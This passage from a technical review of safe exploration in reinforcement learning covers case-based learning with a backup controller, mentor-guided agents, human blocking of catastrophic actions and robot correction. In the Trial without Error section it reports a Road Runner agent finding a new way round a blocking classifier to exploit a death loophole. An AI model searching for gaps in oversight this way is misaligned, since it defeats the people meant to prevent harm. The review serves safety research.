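Low confidence doesn't always mean the learner should ask, either. If a demonstrator passes a box on the left half the time and on the right the other half, the classifier's confidence stays near 50% however many demonstrations it gets, and the learner keeps asking about a choice that makes no difference. Chernova and Veloso's 2008 version used several confidence thresholds instead of one.

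Hans and colleagues (2008) looked for danger directly, using a rule that flags actions that could lead to a fatal transition, defined as one whose reward is below some threshold. The stairwell and the ordinary floor both give a reward of 0, so no threshold can separate them unless an engineer adds a penalty for the stairwell. The learner must also estimate which actions could be fatal before trying them.

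### A case base, a distance and a backup controller

*Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2014) introduces an algorithm, PI-SRL ("policy improvement through safe reinforcement learning"), built around a simpler test of whether the learner has been near the current state before. The teacher is a baseline controller that performs the task safely but far from optimally.

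The learner's policy is a *case base*, a list of entries that each hold a state, an action and an estimate of the state's value. In a new state s, the learner finds the nearest stored state and measures the distance to it:

risk(s) = 0 if the distance is at most θ, and 1 otherwise

When the risk is 0, the state is "known" and the learner uses the action of the nearest case. When the risk is 1, the state is "unknown" and the baseline controller acts. García and Fernández set θ to the average distance between consecutive states when the baseline performs the task.

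The algorithm first copies the baseline and then improves on the copy:

1. The case base starts empty, so the baseline has control. The program stores each unknown state together with the baseline's action.
2. As the case base fills up, the learner acts in more and more states. Whenever it drifts into an unknown one, the baseline takes over and the program stores new cases there.
3. Once the learner acts almost entirely by itself, the program runs more episodes and gives each case the average return that followed it.
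4. The learner starts to explore. In known states it adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the stored action. In unknown states the baseline acts, without noise, until the learner is back in known territory.
5. After an episode that scored within about 5% of the best so far, the program updates the cases. For a known state, it computes the TD error r + γV(s′) − V(s), and if this is positive, it replaces the stored action with the noisy one. It adds the unknown states as new cases with the baseline's actions. When the case base is full, it deletes the cases that the learner uses least.

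The handovers in step 2 are essential. When García and Fernández only stored everything the baseline did in 100 helicopter episodes, they got 600,000 cases and a policy that crashed repeatedly. The copied policy drifted off course, as the cloned drivers of Ross and colleagues did. PI-SRL corrects this much as DAgger does, except that the teacher also takes control in the states where it answers.

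García and Fernández call σ the *risk parameter*. When σ is zero, the learner never finds a better action than those it copied. They advise starting with a tiny value and raising it until the policy is good or the damage becomes too frequent.

### What PI-SRL achieved and what it broke

In the parking task, a simulated car must drive round an obstacle into a garage. The baseline took the long way round and averaged 4.75 points per trial. With σ = 0.09, the learner found the shorter route on the other side and averaged 6.1 points over 500 trials, but it hit a wall or the obstacle in about 79 of them. With σ = 0.0009, it had no collisions but barely improved. With σ = 0.9, it collided more often and scored less than with σ = 0.09.

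In pole balancing, the learner pushes a cart to keep a pole upright on it. The baseline already averaged 9,292 points out of 10,000. At the best noise level, García and Fernández count 126 failures in the first 4,000 trials and 117 in the last 8,000, so the failure rate more than halved. As the policy improved, the stored states clustered more tightly around an upright pole in the middle of the track, and noise became less likely to tip the pole over.

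In the helicopter task, the hovering problem from the 2009 competition, the baseline's average return was −78,036 per episode. Over 5,000 episodes at a medium noise level, PI-SRL averaged about −36,000 and never crashed. At a high noise level, it averaged about −15,100 and crashed occasionally. Martín H. and de Lope's evolutionary method did slightly better, at about −14,300, but crashed far more often, always early in training.

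The last task was to run a simulated company against five hand-coded competitors for 52 rounds of decisions. The baseline made an average profit of 5.24 million euros. At low and medium noise, the company run by PI-SRL never went bankrupt, but its results were weak. At high noise, it earned more than with any rival method but went bankrupt a few times.

PI-SRL compares well with the other methods, but its best policies in all four tasks came with failures. The helicopter task was the only one where it improved greatly without failures. García and Fernández attribute such differences to how far the known states are from the dangerous ones. The helicopter's known states were far from the crash limits from the start, whereas the best route for the car passes close to the obstacle. They add that if the known region borders the dangerous one, the algorithm will often explore into danger. They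 describe PI-SRL as completely safe only if it stops after copying the baseline.

PI-SRL did worse when it started from a poor baseline policy. It still learned to hover a helicopter almost optimally from a policy that crashed occasionally, though it crashed more while learning. When the initial policy crashed in nearly every episode, PI-SRL improved a little and then stopped improving.

### A smoother handover

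The hard threshold treats two nearly identical states very differently. With θ = 0.3, the learner has full control at a distance of 0.29 and none at 0.31. García and Fernández's later version, *Probabilistic Policy Reuse for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2019), lets the chance of following the teacher rise smoothly with distance. A sigmoid curve with a slope of 20 illustrates the idea:

probability of following the teacher = 1 / (1 + exp(−20 × (distance − 0.3)))

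| Distance to the nearest known state | Hard threshold | Smooth version |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.12 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.88 |

The learner now gets some help before it reaches the edge. If it spends ten steps at a distance of 0.2, the teacher acts at least once with probability 72%. But at a distance of 0.4, where the hard rule would always have called the teacher, the learner keeps control in 12% of steps. A designer can reduce that share by lowering the threshold, but the learner will then ask for help more often in familiar states.

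### Why an agent that tries everything ends badly

Distance thresholds are rules of thumb. Theorists have studied what an agent can guarantee when a mistake may be permanent and nobody resets the environment. Without help, it can guarantee very little. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) shows this with two environments that have the same two actions. In the first, one action gives a reward of 1 at every step for as long as the agent keeps taking it, and the other leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever. In the second, the actions swap roles. The agent cannot tell which environment it is in before its first move, so every algorithm does badly in at least one.

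Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove a stronger result about agents that explore thoroughly. They call an agent *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, it eventually does as well as possible from its current position. The standard is relative to that position, so a robot at the bottom of the stairs only has to do as well as it can from there. They show that if no course of action in the true environment leads to near-maximal rewards forever, then with probability 1, any given event, including the agent's own destruction, either happens or permanently stops being within such an agent's reach.

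To see why, suppose an agent that becomes optimal in every environment takes a risky shortcut five times and then never again, although it keeps getting the chance. Another environment could look identical until the sixth attempt, which brings maximal reward forever. The agent would behave the same way there, so it would never make that attempt and never become optimal, which contradicts the assumption. The agent must therefore keep repeating every course of action forever. If each attempt carries a 1% risk of destruction, the chance of surviving a thousand attempts is 0.004%.

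The agent can escape destruction only if destruction becomes unreachable, which the paper's title calls being "incapacitated". That word seems too strong for some cases, since a locked gate at the top of the stairs would also count. The theorem is better read as an argument against trying to become optimal everywhere. An agent that weighs possible gains and losses by their probabilities can stop exploring. In one of Cohen and colleagues' examples, a safe action always gives a reward of 0.5, while another action may start to give a reward of 1 at some unknown time or may never do so. Trying the uncertain action is worthwhile at the start. If it still gives no reward at step 100, the probability that it never will is 102/103. Another attempt is then worth less than 0.46, so the agent should choose the safe action.

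### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues also describe an agent called Mentee, which explores only by letting a mentor choose the action. It starts with a probability for every possible environment and for every mentor policy it considers, and updates both from experience. The more information it expects to gain by watching the mentor for a while, the more likely it is to hand over control. Otherwise, it takes the action with the highest expected return under its current beliefs.

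They prove that Mentee's probability of handing over to the mentor shrinks to zero, and that its long-run performance at least matches the mentor's. The agent begins with finite uncertainty, so it can't keep gaining a fixed amount of information forever. Once it has almost nothing left to learn from the mentor, it can accurately predict what the mentor's policy would earn and would notice if its own policy earned less.

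The mentor doesn't have to be good at the task, but its policy must be one that Mentee considers possible. The proof doesn't assume the mentor is safe, so someone has to choose a mentor who can be trusted to avoid disasters. Even then, Mentee can cause a disaster by itself if it generalises badly.

In a test on a 10-by-10 grid, each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee handed control to the mentor in about 7% of steps. It did better than both the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps.

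Kosoy's agent gets a more precise guarantee from stronger assumptions. There are finitely many states, actions and hypotheses about the environment and the advisor. In every state, the advisor never takes an action that gives up long-term value, and it takes the best long-term action with a probability above some ε. An advisor who moved the cleaning robot at random but never into the stairwell would qualify. The agent works as follows:

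1. It picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, and plans the best policy for it.
2. Before each move, it checks whether every remaining hypothesis gives the advisor some chance of making that move. If so, it makes the move. Otherwise it delegates the choice to the advisor.
3. It updates its probabilities after each step and discards any hypothesis that falls below a cutoff η.
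4. After a fixed number of steps, it picks a new hypothesis.

Each delegation settles part of a disagreement between hypotheses, so it gives the agent at least about ηε of information. With N equally likely hypotheses, the agent has only ln N to learn, so it delegates at most about ln N / (ηε) times. For ten hypotheses, η = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, this is roughly 2,300 delegations, up to a constant. The agent may also discard the true hypothesis, with a probability of at most η(N − 1), or 9% here. Lowering the cutoff η reduces that risk but allows more delegations.

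If the designer tunes the cutoff to how far ahead the agent plans, planning 10,000 times further ahead multiplies the bound on the number of questions by only 10 and cuts the bound on the average loss per step to a tenth. Kosoy measures this loss against the best possible policy, so the agent can end up performing far better than its advisor.

### Learning without a list of possible worlds

Keeping a probability for every possible environment is impractical outside small examples. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, replace it with an assumption close to the one behind PI-SRL. At each step the agent sees an input x and chooses an action, and μ(x, a) is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step. The probability of avoiding it altogether is the product of these numbers. The agent never observes them. It can only ask what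 the mentor would do. The assumption, *local generalisation*, is that advice for one input is nearly as good for a similar one:

|μ(x, mentor's action at x) − μ(x, mentor's action at x′)| ≤ L × distance between x and x′

This isn't enough by itself. If the agent asks on a vanishing share of steps, its probability of causing a catastrophe approaches 1 in the worst case, even though the mentor would certainly avoid one. To prove this, Plaut and colleagues divide the inputs into many small sections and let a coin flip decide the right action in each. The agent never asks about most sections, so it has to guess there. Each wrong guess adds only a little risk, but the agent makes so many that a catastrophe becomes almost certain.

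The mentor's behaviour must therefore follow some pattern. Plaut and colleagues assume that it belongs to a known class of policies that an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless. Their algorithm runs a standard learning method on this class and occasionally asks the mentor at random to keep the method accurate. It also asks whenever the agent is about to take an action that it has not seen the mentor choose for a close enough input. The learning method limits the number of mistakes, and the distance check limits how dangerous each mistake can be. Together, they make the agent's extra risk of catastrophe over the whole run approach zero as the number of steps T grows, while the share of steps on which it asks for help also approaches zero.

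Plaut and colleagues assume nothing about how good the mentor is, and their guarantee is relative to the mentor. If the mentor has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the agent's chance approaches a value no higher than 5%. They suggest that it may be better not to build the application if nobody can provide a mentor who is almost always safe.

The share of steps on which the agent asks a question can also take a very long time to approach zero. With n input features, the bound on this share after T steps shrinks like T^(−1/(4n+2)), ignoring constants and logarithms. For one feature and a million steps, this gives 10%. For the 12 numbers that describe the simulated helicopter's state, it gives 76%, and reaching 10% would take 10⁵⁰ steps. This is a worst-case bound, and real tasks may be much easier.

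An agent could satisfy this theorem by staying safe without achieving anything. The paper left open whether an agent could also earn a high reward in an environment with irreversible actions and no resets. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, proved that it can. The theorem covers infinitely many states, and both the total shortfall in reward and the number of questions grow more slowly than the number of steps. They measure the shortfall against a mentor who starts from the same state and acts independently, so if the agent falls down the stairs at once, the shortfall includes everything the mentor earns afterwards.

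Plaut and colleagues show that any algorithm that can avoid catastrophe in every problem of the 2024 kind also earns nearly as much as the mentor in this problem, so the proof needs no new algorithm. The mentor may again be suboptimal, and unlike Kosoy's agent, theirs is not guaranteed to do better. The bound again gets much weaker as the number of features grows.

### When the learner doesn't know that it should ask

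An agent can recognize an unknown state too late to get help. Suppose the cleaning robot has stored a case for every cell on the safe route. B is a known state, so PI-SRL's rule lets the robot try a variation there, and one variation is the move into the stairwell. The stairwell is an unknown state, but the robot detects this only once it is inside, where no teacher can help. Cohen and colleagues' survey of asking rules includes one under which the agent asks for help when it may soon reach unfamiliar states, which would help if the agent can predict where its actions lead.

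The same example shows that familiar states can be dangerous. In another parking experiment, after the learner had copied the baseline, García and Fernández set the exploration noise to zero but tripled the random disturbances in the car's steering. The policy had never hit anything before, but it then collided repeatedly. For future work, they propose a mechanism to detect known states that lead directly to an error.

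The theorems partly answer both objections because their rules test the action as well as the state. Kosoy's agent would move down from B only if the advisor might do so under every remaining hypothesis. The algorithm from 2024 would look for a nearby input where the mentor moved down, and it would find one at C, right next to B, where the mentor moves down to reach the charger. If the distance threshold is at least one cell, the robot treats the move as familiar and falls. Local generalisation holds on this floor with L = 1 per cell, but this allows neighbouring cells to differ by 1, which is the difference between certain safety and certain disaster.

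Knowing when to ask for help therefore depends on measuring similarity well, which is hardest for large neural networks. Ordinary distance worked for PI-SRL because a few numbers described each state. It works less well for camera images, where switching on a light can change almost every pixel and opening the gate to the stairs can change only a few. Plaut and colleagues point out that their algorithm needs only a distance to the nearest earlier input, which could come from one of many existing detectors of unusual inputs. But the detector would still have to respond to the differences that matter.

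*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested this in CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. During training the coin is always at the far end, so agents learn to run to the end and ignore the coin when it is somewhere else. Asking for help consistently improved performance, but agents whose rule for asking relied on their internal state asked only after they had already made mistakes. The network's internal state did not seem to represent the coin at all, so those rules could not detect that it had moved.

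Asking for help late was still useful in CoinRun, where a mistake does no lasting harm, but it would not be useful on a floor with a stairwell, where the learner could fall before it asks. If the learner's internal features leave out the hazard, a better threshold on those features can't make it ask in time, so someone else who is watching has to warn it.

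## When should a teacher step in, and when should it stop?

A teacher who watches the learner can step in without being asked. The learner then doesn't have to recognise when it is in danger, but the teacher has to decide when it is worth interrupting. In most of the early systems that García and Fernández review, a person stepped in whenever it felt necessary. They point out that nobody had a rule for choosing the best moment.

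Teachers' help took many forms. In Clouse and Utgoff's 1992 system, a person who saw the learner go wrong supplied a single action, which the learner carried out. Maclin and Shavlik's RATLE (1996) let the teacher interrupt at any point and type if-then rules. In later work on keepaway, a simulated ball game, one rule was to hold the ball when the nearest opponent is at least eight metres away. The first version translated this rule into a high Q-value for holding. The next version only required holding to rank above passing, which is easier for a person to judge than a number.

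Thomaz and Breazeal let a person rate each step with a reward between −1 and 1. The rating comes after the action, so it can't prevent the first accident. To prevent that accident, the teacher has to see the learner's chosen action before the machine carries it out, and block it if necessary.

### Blending the teacher's action with the learner's

Rosenstein and Barto (2002), in *Supervised Learning Combined with an Actor-Critic Architecture*, let the teacher and the learner share control at every step. In García and Fernández's notation, the machine carries out

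a = k·a_E + (1 − k)·a_T

where a_T is the teacher's action, a_E is the learner's exploratory action (its policy's choice plus random noise), and k is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the learner's autonomy.

The same k controls what the learner takes from the experience. Its policy shifts in proportion to

k × δ × noise + (1 − k) × (a_T − the policy's own choice)

where δ is the TD error. The first term is reinforcement learning, which moves the policy towards random variations that turned out better than expected. The second is imitation of the teacher.

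Suppose a ship's policy chooses a heading of 35°, the noise adds 5°, the teacher recommends 10°, and δ is 2.

| k | Heading the ship takes | Reinforcement term | Imitation term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13° | +1 | −22.5 | −21.5 |
| 0.5 | 25° | +5 | −12.5 | −7.5 |
| 0.9 | 37° | +9 | −2.5 | +6.5 |

The learner mostly copies the teacher when k is 0.1. When k is 0.9, it moves further from the teacher's heading because its own variation worked well.

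Rosenstein and Barto tested this on a simulated ship that had to cross a current. The teacher always steered straight at the goal and took 1,111 seconds, about twice the optimal time of 537 seconds. Each trial that passed through a place raised the value of k there by about 0.02, so the learner had full control there after roughly 50 trials. The value slowly fell again in places the ship seldom visited. The ship reached the goal on its first trial, which would have been virtually impossible with reinforcement learning alone. Its times improved quickly for about 100 trials and then slowly approached the optimum.

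However, the average of two good actions can be a bad one. If the teacher would pass an obstacle on the left and the learner would pass it on the right, averaging their actions with k = 0.5 steers the ship straight into it. Discrete actions such as "up" and "right" can't be averaged, so for these k becomes the probability of using the learner's choice. Rosenstein and Barto also warn that the teacher's input can quickly undo what the learner has gained by reinforcement.

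A recent version of this idea, *Dynamic Action Interpolation* (Cao, 2025), blends an expert's actions with the learner's using a weight that depends only on training time. It takes just a few lines of code, but the weight doesn't adjust for how much practice the learner has had in its current state.

### Advice on a budget

A teacher with limited time needs to choose its moments. Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, had a trained program teach a beginner by suggesting at most n actions. They compared four rules:

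- **Early advising:** the teacher gives advice in the first n states that the learner meets.
- **Importance advising:** the teacher saves its advice for states where the choice matters.
- **Mistake correcting:** the learner announces each action in advance, and the teacher corrects it only if it is wrong and the state is important.
- **Predictive advising:** the learner announces nothing. The teacher trains a classifier on the learner's recent behaviour and uses its predictions instead.

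The importance of a state is the gap between its best and worst actions:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

Clouse's learners used this gap to decide when to ask for help. Torrey and Taylor calculate it from the *teacher's* Q-values, because their teacher uses it to estimate how much a choice matters.

On the cleaning robot's floor, a teacher with correct Q-values calculates an importance of 9 at B and 7.29 at D, the two cells on the route where a wrong move leads into the stairwell. The importance is 1.9 at C and 1.54 at A. A robot that moves at random unless advised falls on 91% of first outings without help. If the teacher can give two pieces of advice, early advising uses them at D and A and reduces this to 73%, while importance advising with a threshold of 5 reduces it to 59%. With three pieces, early advising is slightly better (36% against 39%), because the route is so short that three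 pieces cover all but the last move.

Torrey and Taylor's main test was Pac-Man. The teacher could give advice 1,000 times, about half the number of steps in one well-played game, while the learner trained for hundreds of games. Importance advising was slightly but consistently better than early advising when teacher and learner were of the same kind, and mistake correcting was better still. Predictive advising came close to mistake correcting when the classifier was right about 80% of the time or more. When the classifier's accuracy fell to 61%, predictive advising did slightly worse than importance advising.

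These comparisons are biased towards the three rules that have an importance threshold, because Torrey and Taylor tried ten thresholds for each teacher and reported the best. The differences were smaller in Mountain Car, where the learner needs less help and no single move wins or loses the episode.

Some learners in Pac-Man had a better description of the game than their teachers. The teachers still helped them by correcting their mistakes, and the learners eventually outperformed the teachers. Torrey and Taylor set the learners' starting values low, because a learner with optimistic values puts off repeating the advised actions.

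The teacher with the highest average score may not be the best choice. Fachantidis, Taylor and Vlahavas (2017), in *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found that the variation in a teacher's score relative to its average was also an important guide to the quality of its advice.

### Blocking catastrophic actions

Setting an advice budget means assuming that the learner can survive when it gets no advice. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tried to prevent every catastrophe from the start of training. They used three Atari games and defined a catastrophe in each: moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the player's own barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner.

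Their method has three stages:

1. A person watches a slowed-down game for about four and a half hours. Whenever the agent chooses a catastrophic action, the person replaces it with a safe one and the agent receives a penalty.
2. A neural network learns to predict which actions the person would block. The researchers set its threshold low, because a needless block does less harm than a missed catastrophe.
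3. The network takes over the watching, and the game runs at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

With this method, agents learned Pong and Space Invaders without causing any catastrophes, while an agent without oversight caused more than 10,000 in each game. The Pong network also stopped an agent that Saunders and colleagues had trained to seek out the forbidden zone.

The method failed in Road Runner. The game has a loophole in which dying at the right moment makes the player repeat part of the first level, where points are easier to earn than on the second. The network blocked the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the very top of the screen to the corner and waited there for the Coyote. The network's training data probably contained too few examples like this for it to recognise the danger. The death rate then rose almost to that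 of an agent without oversight.

Human error caused part of the problem. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the labels and retrained the network, which cut the average death rate by a factor of 20, to one per 10,000 frames, but not to zero. A classifier that performs well on ordinary examples may still fail, because an agent that gets reward from a forbidden action will in effect search for gaps in whatever is blocking it.

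The cost in human time is

hours of watching = time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In Pong, a person took 0.8 seconds per observation, the agent attempted a catastrophe once in every 166 observations, and the automatic overseer needed 120 examples of these attempts. Collecting them takes 4.4 hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, it attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 observations. At that rate, collecting 120 examples would take about 110 days of non-stop watching. An automatic overseer therefore takes longer to train when the agent is cautious, so Saunders and colleagues suggest using agents that seek out catastrophes early, while a person is still there to block them.

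They also chose catastrophes that a person could prevent at the last moment without being good at the game. The stairwell is such a hazard, but a bad investment or a wrong turn hours from the nearest petrol station is not. The person must also have time to react, which rules out many fast tasks.

### Correcting a robot by hand

A person can also take over for a few seconds and show the learner how to recover. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained real robot arms this way in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*. Their system, HIL-SERL, builds on RLPD, the algorithm that draws half of each training batch from old data.

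A person first records 20 to 30 demonstrations, along with some examples of success and failure that the program uses to train a classifier. The classifier rewards the robot only for finishing the task. The robot then practises while the person holds a 3D mouse and takes control when the robot gets stuck or heads for a state it can't recover from. The program stores the person's corrections with both the demonstrations and the robot's own experience, so it draws on them more often during training.

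| Task | Hours of training | Success with HIL-SERL | Success with imitation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping a cable | 1.25 | 100% | 95% |
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 | 100% | 29% |
| Fitting a car dashboard | 2 | 100% | 41% |
| Passing an object between two arms | 2.5 | 100% | 79% |
| Fitting a timing belt | 6 | 100% | 2% |

The imitation learner in this table also received human corrections. It was trained with HG-DAgger, a variant of DAgger in which the person decides when to take over, using as many training episodes as HIL-SERL and a similar number of corrections. Across all tasks, HIL-SERL's policies succeeded every time and took 5.4 seconds on average, while the imitation policies succeeded 49.7% of the time and took 9.6 seconds. Luo and colleagues tested most tasks 100 times, so HIL-SERL's true failure rate on those tasks could still be as high as about 3%.

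The corrections were essential for some tasks but not for others. When Luo and colleagues replaced them with ten times as many demonstrations, success fell to 48% for the memory card and to zero for the dashboard, but stayed at 100% for flipping an object in a pan. They gave no corrections when a robot learned to whip a block out of a Jenga tower, because a person can't usefully intervene mid-stroke.

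These figures also show how the approach handles inconsistent teachers. An imitation learner has to fit every correction, including clumsy ones that contradict each other. HIL-SERL instead uses corrections as experience and learns their value from the reward, so it can discard a slow or awkward movement once it finds a better one. Luo and colleagues give this as one reason its policies are faster.

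Even so, the person can help too much. Luo and colleagues advise against repeatedly taking over for long stretches and finishing the task, because this makes the program overestimate the value of states from which the person always succeeds but the robot would fail. They recommend making short, specific corrections and otherwise letting the robot explore. The share of time under human control fell to zero as the policies improved.

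The time required was modest compared with Saunders and colleagues' estimates. Training the 12 tasks separately took about 24 hours of robot time in total, although a person had to be available for much of it and needed time to set up each task. A low-level controller limited the robot's movements during contact, so random actions were unlikely to break anything. Without the controller, the person would have had to react to every dangerous movement in time.

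Developers have since applied human corrections to *vision-language-action models*, or VLAs, which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. The robotics company Physical Intelligence trained the VLA in *π∗0.6* (2025) with RECAP, a method that combines demonstrations, corrections and the robot's own attempts. A separate network estimates how well the robot is doing, and the program uses this estimate to label each action by whether its advantage is high enough. The VLA learns to produce actions that match a given label. It can therefore learn from poor attempts without copying them, because developers give it the high-advantage label when they want good actions. Earlier work strengthened the effect of such labels when the model was in use, but according to *π∗0.6*, this can push a robot towards extreme and aggressive movements.

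*Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) criticizes several other systems that fine-tune VLAs with human help for using reinforcement learning for the whole task instead of dividing it into stages. Most of these systems still take up a person's time to supervise the robot. *UniIntervene++* (2026) gives much of this work to a second program, which learns when to interrupt the robot, what to do instead and when to return control. A person can still step in for safety.

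### Choosing a sequence of interventions

Turchetta and colleagues (2020) also designed a program that learns how to intervene, but theirs plans a whole course of training. The teacher has a short list of interventions, each with a set of trigger states and a way to reset the learner when it enters one of them. For the cleaning robot, one intervention might catch it on the top step and put it back one cell, while another might carry it back to D. The first lets the robot continue practising immediately, while the second discourages carelessness by setting it back further.

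The teacher checks the learner's progress at intervals and picks the next intervention. It learns a good sequence of interventions by training one learner after another and comparing their final performance. The designer chooses interventions that keep the learner away from danger, so the teacher mainly has to discover which order helps the learner learn fastest. Someone must therefore already know which states should trigger an intervention, and the teacher needs several learners to practise on.

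Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*, call this the closest method to their own, which varies a limit on harm instead of the interventions. Their agent's input includes how much of its harm budget remains. Training starts with a small budget and gradually raises it to the intended level, but lowers it again if the agent causes too much harm. They had noticed that agents seemed to learn extremely unsafe actions quickly, and that smaller budgets led to smaller bursts of harm. In their experiments, varying the budget this way reduced violations during training. They don't expect to eliminate violations by agents that have no model of their surroundings.

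### Withdrawing help

Two methods from 2026 withdraw help according to the learner's measured progress instead of a fixed schedule.

Moroncelli, Zanetti and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Jump-Starting for Reinforcement Learning Robotic Agents*, use a VLA to teach a small, fast policy that trains with PPO in simulation. The VLA never controls the arm. It suggests movements at no more than 20% of steps, and an extra loss pulls the policy towards the *direction* of each suggestion:

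loss = 1 − cosine of the angle between the two movements

If the VLA suggests moving 4 cm to the left and the policy moves 1 cm to the left, this loss is 0. A squared-distance loss would be 9 and would push the policy to copy the size of the movement as well. Moroncelli and colleagues ignore the size because the VLA runs at a lower rate than the policy and is often imprecise.

The teacher makes exponentially fewer suggestions as the learner's average reward improves. It stops permanently when the reward has risen steadily over the latest rounds of training and the improvement exceeds 3. Moroncelli and colleagues chose 3 after seeing that the improvement stayed around 2 while learners were still stuck. A task with a different reward scale might need another value, and they acknowledge that the rule could be unreliable where results vary a lot by chance.

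Moroncelli and colleagues compared the methods after a fixed number of training steps on each of nine simulated tasks. Their method had an average success rate of 78.1%, compared with 34.2% for PPO alone and 35.3% for a version that matched the VLA's whole action and not just its direction. They write that their method was better on all tasks, but by their own success rates it was behind on two. PPO was slightly ahead at lifting a peg upright, and the action-matching version was far ahead on one pick-and-place task, with 86.7% against 39.1%. Each method had only six training runs, and results often varied widely between runs.

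The VLA succeeded about 40% of the time. Two weaker VLAs that succeeded only 10% of the time also sped up learning, apparently because even a bad robot policy often moves in roughly the right direction. Weak VLAs may be useful only when their help is brief and limited to direction. In a separate test on longer tasks, the learner had to match the VLA's actions throughout training. It reached 40.3% with the better VLA and 8.3% with a weaker one.

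Affinita, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Expert Guidance for Efficient On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, have the expert act in the learner's place and let the program learn how often. The procedure is as follows:

1. The program divides each episode into blocks of 100 steps. For each block, it gives control to the expert with probability λ and to the learner otherwise.
2. It compares the results of the expert's blocks with those of the learner's blocks. If the expert does better by a sufficient margin, λ rises. Otherwise it falls.
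3. The learner improves by PPO on its own blocks and imitates the expert on the expert's blocks.
4. When λ reaches zero, the learner continues alone.

The blocks are necessary because the result of a single action depends mostly on what happens afterwards, so changing control at every step would make the comparison too noisy. Without the margin, λ stops falling once the learner is as good as the expert, because neither does better. This happened in 13 of 25 tasks, and the learner never got full control.

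On those 25 simulated control tasks, the method typically reached a good score 2.55 times as fast as PPO alone. None of the fixed schedules that Affinita and colleagues tried worked well on every task. In one cart-and-pole experiment, they made the masses in the expert's model increasingly inaccurate. The learner took full control after 9.8 million steps when the model was exact, and after only 2.2 million when its masses were 90% too low.

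An expert that always fails can still be useful. Affinita and colleagues built a frozen-lake task with slippery ice and holes in a third of the cells. Their expert planned the shortest route as if the ice were not slippery, and it never reached the goal because that route ran along the edges of the holes. The learner kept to the general route but learned to avoid the edges, and it reached the goal in 98.5% of attempts. PPO alone never left the start. A learner that used the expert as a guide policy at the start of each episode succeeded 28% of the time.

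Both methods withdraw help based on reward, which makes sense when the help is meant to save time, but neither checks whether the learner is safe without it. On the frozen lake, the program assigned control at random regardless of where the agent was, and both the expert and the learner could fall into holes as often as training required. A teacher meant to prevent accidents needs a different test, such as how often the learner still attempts dangerous actions that the teacher has to block.

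### What a protected learner fails to learn

Saunders and colleagues measured how often a trained agent still attempted catastrophic actions in Pong. The agent received a large penalty for every blocked attempt, yet after mastering the game it still attempted a catastrophe about once in 80 games. When they stopped it from learning further, the rate fell to about one in 300, and when they also removed the randomness from its choices, the rate fell to zero. They conclude that continued training was making the agent's network forget. Once the agent rarely attempted the forbidden action, it was rarely penalized, and its probability of choosing that action at times drifted up to 30%. The overseeing network therefore had to stay permanently.

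The learner may not even get that far if the program records interventions carelessly. Suppose the cleaning robot tries to drive right from D into the stairwell, and a teacher sends it up to A instead. There are three ways to record this:

- The program stores the robot's intended action with the result of the teacher's action. The Q-value of driving into the stairwell then rises towards 7.29, the value of the safe move, and once the teacher leaves, the robot has no reason to prefer one over the other.
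- The program stores only the teacher's action. The Q-value of driving into the stairwell keeps its starting value. This is harmless if it started at 0, but if every value started at an optimistic 10, the greedy robot will fall as soon as nobody is watching.
- The program stores the intended action with a penalty of 10. Its Q-value moves towards −10 + 7.29 = −2.71, and the robot learns to avoid the move without ever falling.

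Saunders and colleagues used a penalty, while HIL-SERL stores the person's action in place of the robot's. RLIF gives the robot a negative reward when a person steps in. According to *UniIntervene++*, this means the person's corrections no longer have to be nearly optimal. The robot only has to learn to avoid situations that make people intervene, so the person needs to recognise trouble but doesn't need to know the best way out of it.

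A penalty makes the learner depend on the teacher's judgement of what is dangerous. A nervous teacher who always stops the robot at B would teach it to avoid the only safe route to the charger. Teachers can also protect the robot only from hazards that come up while they are watching. Saunders and colleagues point out that all the catastrophes they chose occur near the start of the game, and that waiting for an agent to reach later levels could take a person orders of magnitude longer.

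One suggestion is that the person could take breaks while the agent is far from danger and return when it approaches an unfamiliar region. This would save most of the person's hours, but the program that calls them back must never miss a new kind of catastrophe. It must therefore estimate how dangerous each situation is before anything has gone wrong there.

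## How can a measure of risk set the probability of each action?

Risk-directed exploration uses a formula to turn each action's Q-value and risk value into the probability of taking that action. Nobody has to watch the agent while it trains. García and Fernández list only two methods of this kind, from 2005 and 2013. Doina Precup of McGill University supervised one and co-wrote the other.

The agent in Law's *Risk-Directed Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2005) learns ordinary Q-values and takes risk into account only when it chooses an action. Law objects to earlier methods that made agents cautious by changing their Q-values. One such agent, which Gaskett tested in 2003, assumed the worst outcome of every move. It learned to jump off a cliff straight from its starting cell, because it expected to fall eventually and every step before the fall added a penalty.

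### Unpredictable outcomes and low rewards

Law counts an action as risky if its outcome is hard to predict or its reward is likely to be bad:

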